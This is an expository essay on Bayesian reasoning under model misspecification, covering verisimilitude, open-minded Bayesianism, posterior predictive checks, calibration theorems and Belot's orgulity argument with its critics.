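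Bayes' rule doesn't take such goals into account. In the example of the machine that fails on one day in 1,000, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that is further from the truth by squared error. Someone who measures closeness that way therefore can't interpret the posterior as the probability that a hypothesis is closest to the truth. Vassend notes that the standard arguments for updating by Bayes' rule depend on the standard meaning of probability, so a person who adopts a new meaning may sometimes have reason to update differently.

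### A bridge and two false models

An engineer has to decide whether to strengthen a bridge against the wind. She has two models, Gusty and Calm, both false. After updating, Gusty has a weight of 0.8 and Calm, which fits ordinary weather almost as well, has 0.2. If she leaves the bridge alone, it has a 10 percent chance of collapsing under Gusty and practically none under Calm. Strengthening it costs 5 million dollars, and a collapse would cost 100 million. If the weights were ordinary probabilities, the chance of collapse would be 8 percent and the expected loss from doing nothing 8 million dollars, so she should strengthen the bridge. If she acted on Calm alone, she would leave the bridge as it is, and it could collapse.

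On the verisimilitude interpretation, she knows only that Gusty is probably closer to the truth. The real chance of collapse could still be 4 percent, in which case strengthening would be a waste, or 30 percent. She could follow Vassend's advice and choose a measure of closeness that suits the decision, counting Gusty as closer whenever the real chance is above 5 percent. The 0.8 would then be the probability that strengthening is the right choice. But she can't decide from that probability alone, because it leaves out how much she would lose by choosing wrongly. Suppose the weights were reversed, so that leaving the bridge alone had an 80 percent chance of being right. If the chance of collapse were 50 percent in the remaining cases, doing nothing would have an expected loss of at least 10 million dollars, and she should still strengthen the bridge.

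Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, starts from three claims that cannot all be true: a positive probability for a hypothesis expresses a degree of belief that it is true, the hypothesis belongs to a wider statistical model, and that model is an idealization that the scientist knows or expects to be false. Sprenger gives up the first claim. He instead treats every probability in the analysis, including the prior and the posterior, as the degree of belief a person would have on the supposition that one of the model's hypotheses is correct.

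If we suppose that High is true, the probability of heads is 3/4, so people who disagree about nearly everything can agree on the likelihoods. They may still disagree about the prior weights of Low, Fair and High, because supposing that one of the three is true doesn't determine those weights. Sprenger accepts this, and treats Vassend's criterion of closeness to the truth as one of several ways to choose them.

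The engineer's 8 percent is then what she would believe about the bridge if either Gusty or Calm were correct, and she knows that neither is. Sprenger compares this to calculating a cannonball's path from the law of gravitation and then having to allow for air resistance. Even if every economic model on a list makes three years of growth in Italy almost certain, an economist should believe the forecast only as far as the models capture what drives the economy. Sprenger regards how to make the correction as an open question for everyone who uses models, including Bayesians. His account explains the 0.8, but the engineer still has to judge how far to trust the 8 percent.

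### De Finetti's reply

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti rejected the idea that coins have true chances. He held that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief about observable events. Sprenger notes that de Finetti even considered a probability conditional on a hypothesis meaningful only if someone could verify the hypothesis, and no finite record of flips can verify an exact bias. If there are no true chances, a hypothesis space cannot leave out the true law, because no such law exists.

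De Finetti proved a theorem that explains why people can still calculate as if coins had biases. A person's beliefs are *exchangeable* if they give the same probability to any two sequences that differ only in the order of the outcomes. The observer with three coins, for example, gives a probability of 5/48 to each of the three sequences with two heads and one tail. The theorem says that anyone with exchangeable beliefs about an endless series of flips forecasts exactly like someone with a prior over biases. For some set of weights on the possible values of θ,

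P(a particular sequence of n flips with k heads) = weighted average of θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k)

On this view, the weights are coefficients in a formula for forecasting flips. A weight of 0.8 on a hypothesis does not express a belief in it, so there is no interpretive problem. Only the mixture's forecasts matter. For the engineer, 8 percent is her probability that the bridge will collapse, and she should strengthen the bridge.

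The reply works if the mixture's forecasts really are her beliefs. An engineer who suspects that both models omit something important doesn't have the 8 percent degree of belief that the calculation gives. The reasoner with Demski's two coins is practically certain that 10,000 flips will not come out close to half heads, which hardly anyone believes about a coin. So a subjectivist still faces a version of the realizability question, namely whether the mixture leaves out possibilities that the person takes seriously.

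A forecaster can do badly even without believing in true chances. If the record alternates between heads and tails, an observer with a smooth prior over all biases never improves on a forecast of about 1/2, because exchangeable beliefs ignore order. A person who initially gave some weight to alternation soon forecasts with almost no error. De Finetti could say that the two simply began with different beliefs, but this does not help the first observer, who may notice the pattern after 1,000 flips and want to use it but cannot do so by Bayes' rule.

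### "Something else"

One precaution is to include the hypothesis "something else", which philosophers call a catch-all, from the start. This doesn't help someone who already knows that every named model is false, because, as Sprenger points out, the catch-all would then get all the probability. It helps a reasoner who is unsure whether any named hypothesis is true.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, give the example of a food inspector who tests dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of being infected in a careful kitchen and a 20 percent chance in a careless one. All five dishes she tests are positive. This multiplies the odds that the kitchen is careless rather than careful by 20^5, or 3.2 million. But she now wonders whether the test strips are contaminated, which would make every result positive.

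Suppose she had given each kind of kitchen a prior of 0.45 and "something else" a prior of 0.1. To update, she needs the probability of five positives given "something else". If that probability is 1, as it would be for contaminated strips, the posterior for a careless kitchen is about 0.14 percent. If it is one in a million, the posterior is above 99.9 percent. "Something else" doesn't determine the probability, because it contains everything she hasn't thought of. Only the ratio between the posteriors of the two named hypotheses is unaffected by it.

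Physicists can sometimes make the catch-all more specific. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) does this for supersymmetry, a proposed extension of particle physics. For each piece of evidence that supersymmetry would explain, the paper adds the hypothesis that some other viable theory explains it. Because this hypothesis is defined by what it explains, physicists can tell how it bears on the evidence without knowing what the other theory is. But they still have to decide how probable such an unknown theory is, and the support for supersymmetry depends heavily on their answer.

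The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 to leave the catch-all without a number. Scientists would reason about the hypotheses that someone had seriously proposed and add new ones as they came up. Wenmackers and Romeijn developed this into what they call open-minded Bayesianism, which has two main versions. In the *vocal* version, the catch-all has a prior τ and a likelihood x(e), but both remain symbols:

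P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / ( Σ P(e | g) × P(g) + τ × x(e) )

The sum runs over the named hypotheses g. When someone proposes a new theory, its prior comes out of τ. Sterkenburg and de Heide object that it is unclear what these symbols stand for. If τ has no definite value, there may be no limit on how much probability one can take from it.

In the *silent* version, every probability is conditional on the current list, much as in Sprenger's account. When adding a new hypothesis, the reasoner chooses a posterior p for it and multiplies the probabilities of the others by 1 − p. The inspector might give "contaminated strips" a probability of 0.9, which would reduce the other two hypotheses to a tenth of their previous probabilities and leave "careless" still 3.2 million times as probable as "careful". *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) attributes this way of enlarging the list to the statistician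 Dennis Lindley, who called it "extending the conversation".

A new hypothesis can also gain support from old evidence. If the inspector decides that she should have given contaminated strips a prior of 1 percent and splits the rest equally between the two kitchens, the five positives raise the probability of contamination to about 98 percent. Demski's reasoner might likewise add "fair coin" after seeing 5,050 heads in 10,000 flips. That record is more than 10^240 times as probable on a fair coin as on the 2/3 hypothesis, so with almost any positive prior, the fair coin immediately becomes the most probable hypothesis.

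Crediting new hypotheses with old evidence is dangerous, however, because anyone can invent a hypothesis to fit a known record. Suppose a coin is fair and that hypothesis is already on the list. Before every flip, somebody proposes "the record so far, followed by heads forever", and a silent open-minded Bayesian gives the new hypothesis a posterior of 1/2. The forecast probability of heads is then always at least 3/4, when it should be 1/2. Sterkenburg and de Heide show that all versions of open-minded Bayesianism can fail to converge on the truth even when it is on the list.

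One repair is to judge new hypotheses only on future data. The reasoner treats a new hypothesis as if it had assigned the past data the same probability that the reasoner did, and limits the priors that new hypotheses can receive. This restores a guarantee of convergence once the true hypothesis is on the list, but a new hypothesis can no longer gain weight quickly from old evidence. If Demski's reasoner adds the fair coin with a weight of 1 percent under this rule, it needs about 80 more flips, on average, before the fair coin has as much weight as a 2/3 hypothesis that started with the other 99 percent.

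Solomonoff's universal prior would avoid the choice. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains, its class already contains every reasonable hypothesis, so a newly considered one gets the weight it should have had all along. A hypothesis that has the record of past data written into it needs a long program, so it gets little weight. But no computer can calculate this prior, so practical reasoners still need a way to notice that their list of hypotheses is too short.

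### Checking models from outside

Statisticians often discover that a model is false, usually by comparing it with the data. Gelman and Shalizi (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that such comparisons are central to good Bayesian work and lie outside Bayes' rule. An idealized Bayesian agent can only redistribute probability among the hypotheses in its prior, so the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known". A statistician can also throw the model out.

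One method is the posterior predictive check. The statistician fits the model, uses it to simulate new data sets of the same size, and looks for systematic differences between these and the real data. To put a number on a difference, one picks a statistic T and calculates

P( T(simulated data) > T(actual data) | actual data )

A very small value means that data as extreme as the real data would be rare under the fitted model. After 10,000 flips with 5,050 heads, Demski's reasoner is practically certain of the 2/3 hypothesis. Simulations from that hypothesis have about 6,667 heads, with a standard deviation of 47. The real count is 34 standard deviations lower, so T could be the number of tails. The reasoner can reject both hypotheses without having considered that the coin might be fair.

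Gelman and his colleagues worked this way in a study of how income affects votes for US presidential candidates. Their first model assumed the effect was the same in every state. Graphs of the survey data showed that this model didn't fit, so they let the effect vary by state. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, that model also failed when they tried to estimate votes by ethnic group, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

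Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as an assumption that keeps estimates from following the data too closely, and they test it along with the rest of the model. They don't treat it as a statement of belief, because most statisticians think every hypothesis in their model is false, and a prior that stated their beliefs would assign zero probability to all of them. They check the model to find out how it fails, since they already know that it does.

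The psychologist John Kruschke accepted that checks are essential, but argued in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* (2013) that the p-value they produce is a poor guide. He generated 50 data points around a curve and fitted a straight line. The curvature was easy to see on a graph. To measure it, he added up how far the two end points lay above the line and subtracted the same quantity for the two middle points. The check gave a p-value of 0.116, too large to reject the line. When he added a term for curvature to the model and estimated it by Bayes' rule, the 95 percent interval for the term ran from 0.201 to 0.258, which excludes zero. An analyst who wants to reject a model can also keep trying statistics until one gives a small p-value. Kruschke prefers to add the suspected pattern to a larger model and use Bayes' rule to assess it.

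The coin that alternates between heads and tails supports his complaint. Counting heads gives no reason to doubt that the coin is fair, but counting switches does, because 10,000 flips contain 9,999 switches and a fair coin would produce about 5,000. Yet only someone who already suspects a pattern in the order would think of counting switches.

Kruschke's analyst had to see the curve before adding it. Kruschke suggests that this seeing may itself be Bayesian, since some cognitive scientists describe perception as inference over a vast library of possible patterns, each with a prior. If so, the wider hypothesis space is in the analyst's head, and nobody can write it down or check that it contains the truth. In their *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'* (2013), Gelman and Shalizi grant that Kruschke may be right and say they would like to see the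 process automated. They can nearly imagine an artificial intelligence that fits and expands models, but not how it would judge a mismatch between model and data without a "homunculus" inside it to look at the graphs. They also say they have no settled answer to how large a discrepancy must be before it matters.

Richard Morey, Jan-Willem Romeijn and Jeffrey Rouder raised a different objection. As Gelman and Shalizi summarize it, a statistician who treats the prior as a mere device can no longer say clearly what the posterior means, and so learns less when simulations from it fail to match the data. Gelman and Shalizi concede that someone who refuses to commit to a belief loses a chance to refute it. Morey and colleagues would keep using the relative probabilities of models, which Gelman and Shalizi distrust because they can depend heavily on arbitrary details of the priors.

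Morey and colleagues recommend stating odds instead of probabilities, to avoid claiming that any model is true. Vassend replies that odds of 5 to 1 between two models that are neither true nor false are as puzzling as a probability. Odds also give the engineer too little information, because odds of 4 to 1 for Gusty over Calm are compatible with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but also with probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0002 and almost all the probability on "something else".

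### Bayes' rule as an optimization

Another way to make sense of the weights is to stop reading them as probabilities of anything. Jewson credits the clearest account to Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, who in 2016 described the posterior as the solution to an optimization problem. Among all possible sets of weights q on the hypotheses, Bayes' rule picks the one that minimizes

(average log loss of the hypotheses on the data, weighted by q) + KL(q ‖ prior)

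The first term is small if q gives more weight to hypotheses that have fitted the data well, and the second is small if q stays near the prior. After heads, heads, tails, heads, the observer with three coins could leave the weights at 1/3 each, for a total of 3.16. Putting all the weight on High, which fits the data best, gives 2.25 for the loss and 1.10 for the distance from the prior, or 3.35 in total. The Bayesian posterior gives 2.82, the lowest possible total.

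This calculation requires only that the sum is a sensible thing to minimize, not that any hypothesis is true. The justification for using KL divergence in the second term is that it makes updating *coherent*. Someone who processes half of the data and then uses the result as a prior for the other half ends up with the same weights as someone who processes all of it at once.

The optimization also works with losses other than log loss. For the machine that fails on one day in 1,000, using squared error would shift the weights to the forecaster with the lower average squared error. But a new loss has no natural scale. With unscaled squared error, the weights would take about 57,000 days, on average, to go from 50/50 to 99/1. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 cuts this to about 57 days without changing the ranking of the hypotheses. Jewson warns that the optimization alone does not make the resulting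 spread of weights meaningful, so statisticians have to calibrate it with a learning rate.

This reading explains why Gusty has more weight than Calm, but it gives the engineer no reason to use the weights as probabilities of disaster. Even with log loss, the optimization scores each hypothesis separately, whereas her 8 percent is an average across the hypotheses.

### Weights chosen for prediction

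In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, Yann McLatchie and colleagues score the mixture instead of its members. If h(xᵢ) is the probability of the i-th of n independent observations under hypothesis h, the two methods compare as follows.

| Method | Quantity that the weights q minimize |
|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | (1/n) × Σᵢ Σₕ q(h) × (−ln h(xᵢ)) + KL(q ‖ prior) / n |
| Prediction-oriented posterior | (1/n) × Σᵢ −ln( Σₕ q(h) × h(xᵢ) ) + KL(q ‖ prior) / n |

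The formulas differ only in whether one takes the logarithm before or after averaging. In both, the prior's influence fades as n grows.

The difference is large for Demski's two coins. Let q be the weight on the 2/3 hypothesis, so that the mixture gives heads a probability of (1 + q)/3. The average loss in Bayes' rule is linear in q, so even a small lead for heads or tails eventually puts nearly all the weight on one hypothesis, given enough flips. The mixture's loss is instead a curve, which is lowest where the forecast matches the share of heads so far. After 10,000 flips with 5,050 heads, the mixture's loss is lowest at a q of about 0.515, while Bayes' rule gives odds of 2^100 to one in favor of the 2/3 hypothesis. As the share of heads approaches one half, the best q for the mixture approaches 1/2, where the mixture gives heads the fair coin's true probability.

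If the coin instead lands heads 60 percent of the time, q approaches 0.8, because 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. The 2/3 hypothesis is false, and its weight of 0.8 is its share in the average that forecasts best, not the probability that it is true or closest to the truth. Bayes' rule would send the weight to 1, since 2/3 is closer to 0.6 than 1/3 is.

McLatchie and colleagues also tried the method on a regression problem in which the effect of one variable was +2 or −2 at random. Under log loss the best single value is 0, which would suggest that the variable has no effect. An even mixture of +2 and −2 describes the data exactly, and the prediction-oriented posterior can recover it.

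They prove that if some weighted average of the hypotheses matches the truth, the method's forecasts converge to the truth, and the error shrinks roughly like ln(n)/√n. If a single hypothesis is true, the method forecasts about as well as the standard one. If no average matches the truth, some error remains. For instance, no weighting of the hypotheses 1/3 and 2/3 can match a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time. The engineer would have a similar problem if every model she averaged understated the strongest gusts, and collapses are too rare for the data to reveal the error quickly.

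The prediction-oriented method gives up coherent updating. Suppose Demski's reasoner starts with even weights and sees one head and then one tail. If it processes the two flips together, both this method and Bayes' rule leave the weights even. If it processes them one at a time, Bayes' rule moves the weight on the 2/3 hypothesis to 0.667 and back to 0.5. The prediction-oriented method moves it to 0.647 after the head and, if the reasoner treats that as the new prior, to 0.487 after the tail. With the flips in the opposite order, the result is 0.513. To get the right answer with this method, the reasoner has to keep the whole record and start again from the original prior after every flip.

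## Whether a Bayesian must be certain of learning the truth

Forecasters who doubt that any of their hypotheses is true can still aim to be calibrated. *Reflective Bayesianism* lists five beliefs that might justify a Bayesian, and the last is that one is calibrated or can easily become so. This seems easier to defend than realizability, because anyone can compare past forecasts with what happened. But a coherent Bayesian is certain of being calibrated before making any comparison, and equally certain of reaching the truth on a wide range of questions. Philosophers disagree about whether this certainty is harmless.

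### Calibration and accuracy

By Demski's definition, a forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability p and every margin ε greater than zero, the events it gave a probability within ε of p occur with a long-run frequency that is also within ε of p.

On the sequence 010101..., a constant forecast of 1/2 is calibrated but misses the pattern, and a constant forecast of 1/3 is not even calibrated. A forecaster can also be accurate without being calibrated. One who sees the pattern but always gives the correct next digit a probability of only 0.9 loses just 0.11 nats per observation, yet is not calibrated, because the events given a probability of 0.9 always happen.

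Simple corrections would not improve a calibrated forecaster's results. Demski's example is someone who bets on the alternating sequence as if it came from a fair coin. Making all of this person's bets more cautious or more daring would not improve the results, but it could help someone who said 1/3 instead of 1/2.

In *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), the philosopher Gordon Belot uses a more general definition of calibration, which comes from the statistician Philip Dawid. The forecasts are probabilities of snow. The discrepancy on a day is 1 minus the forecast if it snows, and 0 minus the forecast if it doesn't. A selection rule picks days using only the earlier weather and the forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated with respect to a rule if the average discrepancy on the selected days tends to zero, or if the rule selects only finitely many days. On the alternating sequence, a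 constant forecast of 1/2 is calibrated with respect to the rule that selects every day, but not the rule that selects even-numbered days, because the average discrepancy on those days is 1/2.

*Computable* calibration means passing every selection rule that a computer could apply. *High-low* calibration is far weaker and requires passing only two rules, one that selects the days with a forecast of at least 1/2 and one that selects all other days.

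### Dawid's theorem

Dawid proved in 1982 that coherent Bayesians are certain of being calibrated. In Belot's restatement, anyone who updates a prior over the possible sequences by Bayes' rule gives probability zero to the set of sequences on which they would fail to be computably calibrated.

To see why, suppose the forecast is 0.7. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the discrepancy will be 0.3 with probability 0.7 and −0.7 with probability 0.3, which averages zero. A selection rule must select each day before its weather is known, so it can't shift this average. Over many selected days, the discrepancies mostly cancel. By the same probabilities, their average over n selected days has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n, or at most 0.005 after 10,000 days.

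The theorem covers every prior, including bad ones. Demski's reasoner, who thinks a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, is certain of being calibrated. If the coin is fair, this reasoner nearly always forecasts close to 1/3 or 2/3, but heads comes up half the time in both cases. The average discrepancy on the high-forecast flips approaches −1/6, so the reasoner almost certainly fails even the high-low test.

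### Snow whenever the forecast is low

In 1985 David Oakes and Dawid showed that no forecaster is calibrated on every sequence. An opponent who controls the weather could make it snow exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 1/2. On days with a forecast of 1/2 or more it never snows, so every discrepancy is −1/2 or lower. On the other days it always snows, so every discrepancy is above 1/2. At least one kind of day occurs infinitely often, and the average discrepancy on those days can't tend to zero.

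The construction resembles Putnam's diagonal argument, and it likewise produces a strict alternation against the observer with the hypotheses Low, Fair and High. Neither argument needs a real opponent, because a forecasting rule determines the sequence on which it fails, and that sequence could also occur by accident. Choosing forecasts at random doesn't help if the opponent sees the chosen forecast before deciding the weather. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra studied a version in which the opponent must decide before the random choice, and in that version a forecaster can stay calibrated.

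Mark Schervish showed that every forecaster fails on uncountably many sequences, not just one, and that there are uncountably many sequences on which all computable forecasters fail. He concluded that "noncalibrability is as much the normal state as calibrability". Dawid replied that the sequences on which all computable forecasters fail must still be sparse in some sense, because any computable Bayesian gives them a total probability of zero.

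### Failure on typical sequences

Belot answers Dawid with a notion of size from topology that doesn't depend on anyone's prior. The Banach–Mazur game illustrates it. Two players take turns writing blocks of 0s and 1s, each as long as they like, and the blocks join up into an infinite sequence. Player 1 wants the sequence to belong to a given set A, and Player 2 wants to keep it out. If Player 2 has a strategy that always wins, A is *meagre*, which topologists treat as negligibly small. A property is *typical* if the sequences without it form a meagre set.

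(The usual definition gives the same result. A set is nowhere dense if every finite record has a continuation that no member of the set shares, and a meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets.)

The periodic sequences, which repeat one block forever, form a meagre set. There are only countably many of them, so Player 2 can list them and, on her nth turn, write something that rules out the nth.

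Belot proves that every forecaster fails the high-low test on typical sequences. Let A be the set of sequences on which a given forecaster passes. On her turn, Player 2 writes 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, as the opponent did with the snow. She stops when the average discrepancy is above 0.25 on the low-forecast days or below −0.25 on the high-forecast days.

Player 2 can always reach one of these targets. No earlier discrepancy on a low-forecast day was below −1/2, and each one she adds is above 1/2, so she needs to add slightly more than three for every earlier one. The same holds on the high-forecast days with the signs reversed. After 100 bits, another 301 are always enough. Player 1 can bring the averages back toward zero on the next turn, but Player 2 can then push one of them away again. At least one average is therefore more than 0.25 from zero infinitely often,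 so the forecaster fails.

There are only countably many computable forecasters, and a union of countably many meagre sets is meagre, so they all fail on typical sequences. Belot accepts that this need not trouble a practical statistician, for whom calibration over an infinite future is a remote concern. He is arguing against the claim that rationality requires everyone to have coherent probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule.

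### The orgulity argument

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, extends the complaint from calibration to learning the truth. ("Orgulity" is an old word for pride.) In one of his examples, a person sees a sequence one bit at a time and wants to know whether the whole sequence is periodic. No finite record can settle this, because any finite record could be the start of a periodic sequence or of one that isn't periodic.

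In *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, Weatherson (2016) describes a prior for this question that gives half its weight to a fair coin and half to the periodic sequences. A periodic sequence whose shortest repeating block has k bits gets a share of 1/(4^k − 1) of the second half. After 01001001, which looks like 010 repeating, the probability that the sequence is periodic is about 80 percent. A ninth bit of 1 breaks the pattern and cuts that probability to 0.4 percent. If all nine bits then repeat twice more, the probability rises to 99.8 percent.

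Belot calls a prior *open-minded* about a question if some continuation of any record would bring the probability up to at least 1/2 and another would bring it below 1/2. In the Banach–Mazur game, Player 2 can do both on every turn. Typical sequences therefore make an open-minded reasoner switch sides forever. Yet by a theorem that goes back to Paul Lévy and Joseph Doob, a Bayesian reasoner satisfies

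P( P(H | first n observations) tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false ) = 1

for every claim H about the sequence to which the prior assigns a probability. The reasoner thus gives zero probability to the *failure set*, the sequences on which this convergence does not happen. In steps, Belot's argument is:

1. If the sequences that would defeat a person's inquiry are typical, the person may reasonably think there is some chance of never reaching the truth.
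2. A Bayesian has to give that possibility probability zero.
3. A correct theory of rationality does not forbid reasonable attitudes.
4. Therefore Bayesianism is not a correct theory of rationality.

Belot doesn't claim that Bayesians learn less than other people. Any open-minded method of guessing whether the sequence is periodic fails on typical sequences, but someone who uses a non-Bayesian method can admit this. Changing the prior doesn't help. If a prior fails on only countably many sequences, a Bayesian can move a little weight to each of them, but the new prior will fail on infinitely many others.

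Belot argues against dismissing the failure set as a collection of sceptical fantasies, like the idea that life is a dream, because observations will eventually refute every false sequence but could not refute a fantasy of that kind. A Bayesian might instead forbid open-minded priors, but someone studying a physical system that is probably chaotic, such as the tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion, might sensibly hold that no finite record could settle whether its motion is periodic. Forbidding open-minded priors also wouldn't avoid the calibration result, which applies to every prior.

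Bayesians are also as certain of learning the truth in hard problems as in easy ones. With a coin, a prior that gives positive weight to every interval of biases will lead to the true bias with chance 1, whatever that bias is. This condition can replace realizability for a smooth prior over coins, but David Freedman showed in the 1960s that the corresponding condition is not enough for processes with infinitely many possible outcomes. A Bayesian whose prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth can still grow more and more certain of a particular false hypothesis, despite being certain of reaching the truth.

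### Does typical failure call for humility?

In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues attack the first premise. They read Belot as relying on the rule that nobody should give probability 1 to a meagre set, and they show that this rule rules out ordinary beliefs. Anyone who thinks a coin is fair is certain that the share of heads will approach one half. The set of sequences in which it does so is meagre, because Player 2 can always write enough heads to raise the share to 90 percent (after 100 flips, 900 heads in a row are enough).

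They also consider a stricter rule, that every meagre set should get probability zero. A person who followed it would have to be certain that the share of heads will swing forever between values arbitrarily close to 0 and arbitrarily close to 1, and would stay certain whatever flips they saw, which is hardly modest. Cisewski and colleagues propose instead to measure modesty by whether people with different opinions would come to agree after seeing the same evidence, which they base on the merging theorem of Blackwell and Dubins.

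Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, rightly point out that Belot doesn't need either rule. His first premise is only that humility is permissible, which is consistent with being certain about a fair coin's long-run frequency. But they add that his argument still lacks an explanation of when and why confidence should follow topological typicality. The fair coin shows why one is needed, since almost nobody thinks confidence should follow typicality there.

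In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando studies how widespread the conflict is. She identifies several classes of questions for which a Bayesian converges to the truth on typical sequences, and proves that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which this fails. An easy question is whether a 1 will ever appear. If the prior rules out no finite record, the Bayesian can fail to converge to the truth only if every digit is 0.

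Simon Huttegger objects to the role of infinity in the argument. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), he argues that most of Belot's worries go away if we consider learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. Bayesians can be modest about finite stages. Weatherson gives the example of someone who will see the first of three fair coin flips and wants to know whether most of the three will be heads. This person knows that, after the first flip, their credence has only a 75 percent chance of being on the right side of 1/2. In *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), Huttegger accepts that some claims may stay out of reach of any finite inquiry, and proposes a nonstandard theory of probability to express this.

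Looking at finite stages helps less with calibration. The reasoner with two coins can be visibly miscalibrated after 10,000 flips of a fair coin, despite having given this almost no chance beforehand. The reasoner is no longer strictly certain of being well calibrated, but is still too close to certain to count as humble.

### Probability without countable additivity

The second premise depends on countable additivity, the axiom that if countably many claims exclude one another, the probability that one of them is true equals the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity requires this only for finitely many claims. Bruno de Finetti rejected the stronger axiom because it rules out believing that a lottery with one ticket for every whole number is fair. Since some ticket must win, the tickets' equal probabilities would have to sum to 1, but they sum to zero if each is zero and to infinity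 otherwise. With finite additivity alone, every ticket can have probability zero while the probability that some ticket wins is 1.

Countable additivity produces certainty about the long run because it ties claims about infinite sequences to claims about finite ones. With Weatherson's prior, for example, one can test whether an infinite sequence is periodic by checking whether its first 40 bits fit a repeating block of 20 bits or fewer. The prior gives a probability of less than two in a million to this test being wrong, so someone with this prior is in effect already convinced that a short record is enough to tell whether the sequence is periodic.

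Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, therefore replies that Belot's argument has no force against Bayesians who require only finite additivity. In his example, as Cisewski and colleagues reconstruct it, a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time up to some unknown flip and 10 percent of the time from then on, or the reverse. The change is certain to come, but the probability that it comes at any particular flip is zero, as with the lottery tickets. An observer who sees about 90 percent heads therefore thinks that the change is still ahead and that the long-run frequency will be 10 percent. Once the change has happened, the share of heads drifts towards 10 percent, and the observer becomes ever more certain, wrongly, that the long-run frequency will be 90 percent.

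Cisewski and colleagues object that the observer always gives probability zero to having already seen the change, and so always expects to be right. They agree that other finitely additive priors fail to converge. For example, if the first rate is 50 percent whichever way the coin later changes, the observer's probabilities for the two long-run frequencies stay at 1/2 forever. But they consider such a prior unreasonable, because an observer who holds it knows in advance that no flip will give evidence about which long-run frequency is the true one.

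Nielsen and Stewart defend Elga against Cisewski and colleagues, who objected that his observer is humble about one claim but not about a closely related one. They reply that humility only has to be permissible. They also prove the stronger result that, for any probabilities over finite records, there is a finitely additive prior that agrees with them on every finite record and gives probability 1 to every typical set. Someone could therefore bet on any finite number of flips as if the coin were fair and still expect failure whenever failure is typical.

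*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) replies that this is humility in name only. It calls a sequence *deceptive* for a claim if the sequence leads the reasoner to certainty in the wrong answer about that claim. One of Nielsen and Stewart's constructions gives, say, 90 percent of its weight to an ordinary prior over coins and 10 percent to a finitely additive one that assigns probability 1 to every typical set. A reasoner with this mixed prior gives a probability of 10 percent to the claim that the share of heads will swing forever between values near 0 and values near 1. At each stage, the finitely additive part assigns probability 1 to one particular record of flips, so on every sequence but one, its weight falls to zero after a finite number of flips. From then on the reasoner gives the claim probability zero, whether it is true or false.

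This person admits at the outset to a 10 percent chance of being deceived, but later makes exactly the same decisions as someone who never admitted it. The version that agrees with ordinary beliefs on all finite records has a different fault, since anyone who holds it is certain from the start that the share of heads will swing forever and can't learn otherwise. Elga, Nielsen and Stewart showed that finite additivity permits humility, but in these cases it has no effect on what the person learns or does.

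Weatherson keeps countable additivity but drops the requirement that a person have a single prior. He constructs a set of priors in which each prior gives probability 1 to its own success, but probability at least 1/2 to sequences on which the set as a whole never settles on the right answer. He admits that no rational person would hold this set. For example, it gives no serious weight to a coin having a bias other than 1/2, and it stops being modest once a block has repeated twice and started a third time. He intended it only to prove that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible.

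### Two games in the Garden of Eden

In *Edenic Orgulity*, Belot (2023) has since offered a version that uses little topology and doesn't rely on open-mindedness. A gardener in Eden flips a fair coin to choose between two other coins, one whose bias is a rational number (a ratio of whole numbers) and one whose bias is irrational, and tosses the chosen coin forever. A player wins a piece of fruit in the first game if their guesses converge on the long-run frequency of heads, and in the second if their guesses settle on the right answer to whether that frequency is rational. Losers get something very unpleasant.

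In the first game, a player who always guesses the share of heads so far will win with probability 1, whatever the bias is. No strategy does this for the second game. Every strategy either has some chance of losing for each rational bias in some interval, or has no chance of winning for an uncountable set of irrational biases that has members in every interval. Belot thinks a cautious person may rationally play the first game and decline the second. A Bayesian who values the fruit has to play both, because Bayesians are certain of winning both.

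Suppose a Bayesian gives every fraction some weight and spreads the rest evenly over all biases from 0 to 1. If the bias is a fraction, the Bayesian wins with chance 1 because that fraction has positive prior weight. If it is irrational, its exact value has prior weight zero. The Bayesian still wins for almost all irrational biases, but loses if the bias is one of the rare numbers that fractions approximate extremely closely, since one fraction after another will look exactly right for a long time. So the Bayesian is certain of winning only because he or she believes the gardener did not pick one of those numbers, though the gardener said nothing about them. Belot objects that Bayesians treat such guesses just like known chances when they decide what to do.

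Every decision under uncertainty requires some guess of this kind, as a Bayesian could reply, but that doesn't explain why the Bayesian has to be certain of the guess. To doubt it, the Bayesian would need to assign some probability to particular dangerous numbers, of which there are uncountably many.

### Watching one's own record

Someone who gives up certainty that they will learn the truth might still hope to correct mistakes as they appear. Demski first rejects the argument "If I thought I was miscalibrated, I would adjust my beliefs, so I must be calibrated." People can suspect that they are miscalibrated without knowing in which direction. If they do know, the adjustment may be a legitimate non-Bayesian update, but being willing to make it doesn't show that the original probabilities were fine.

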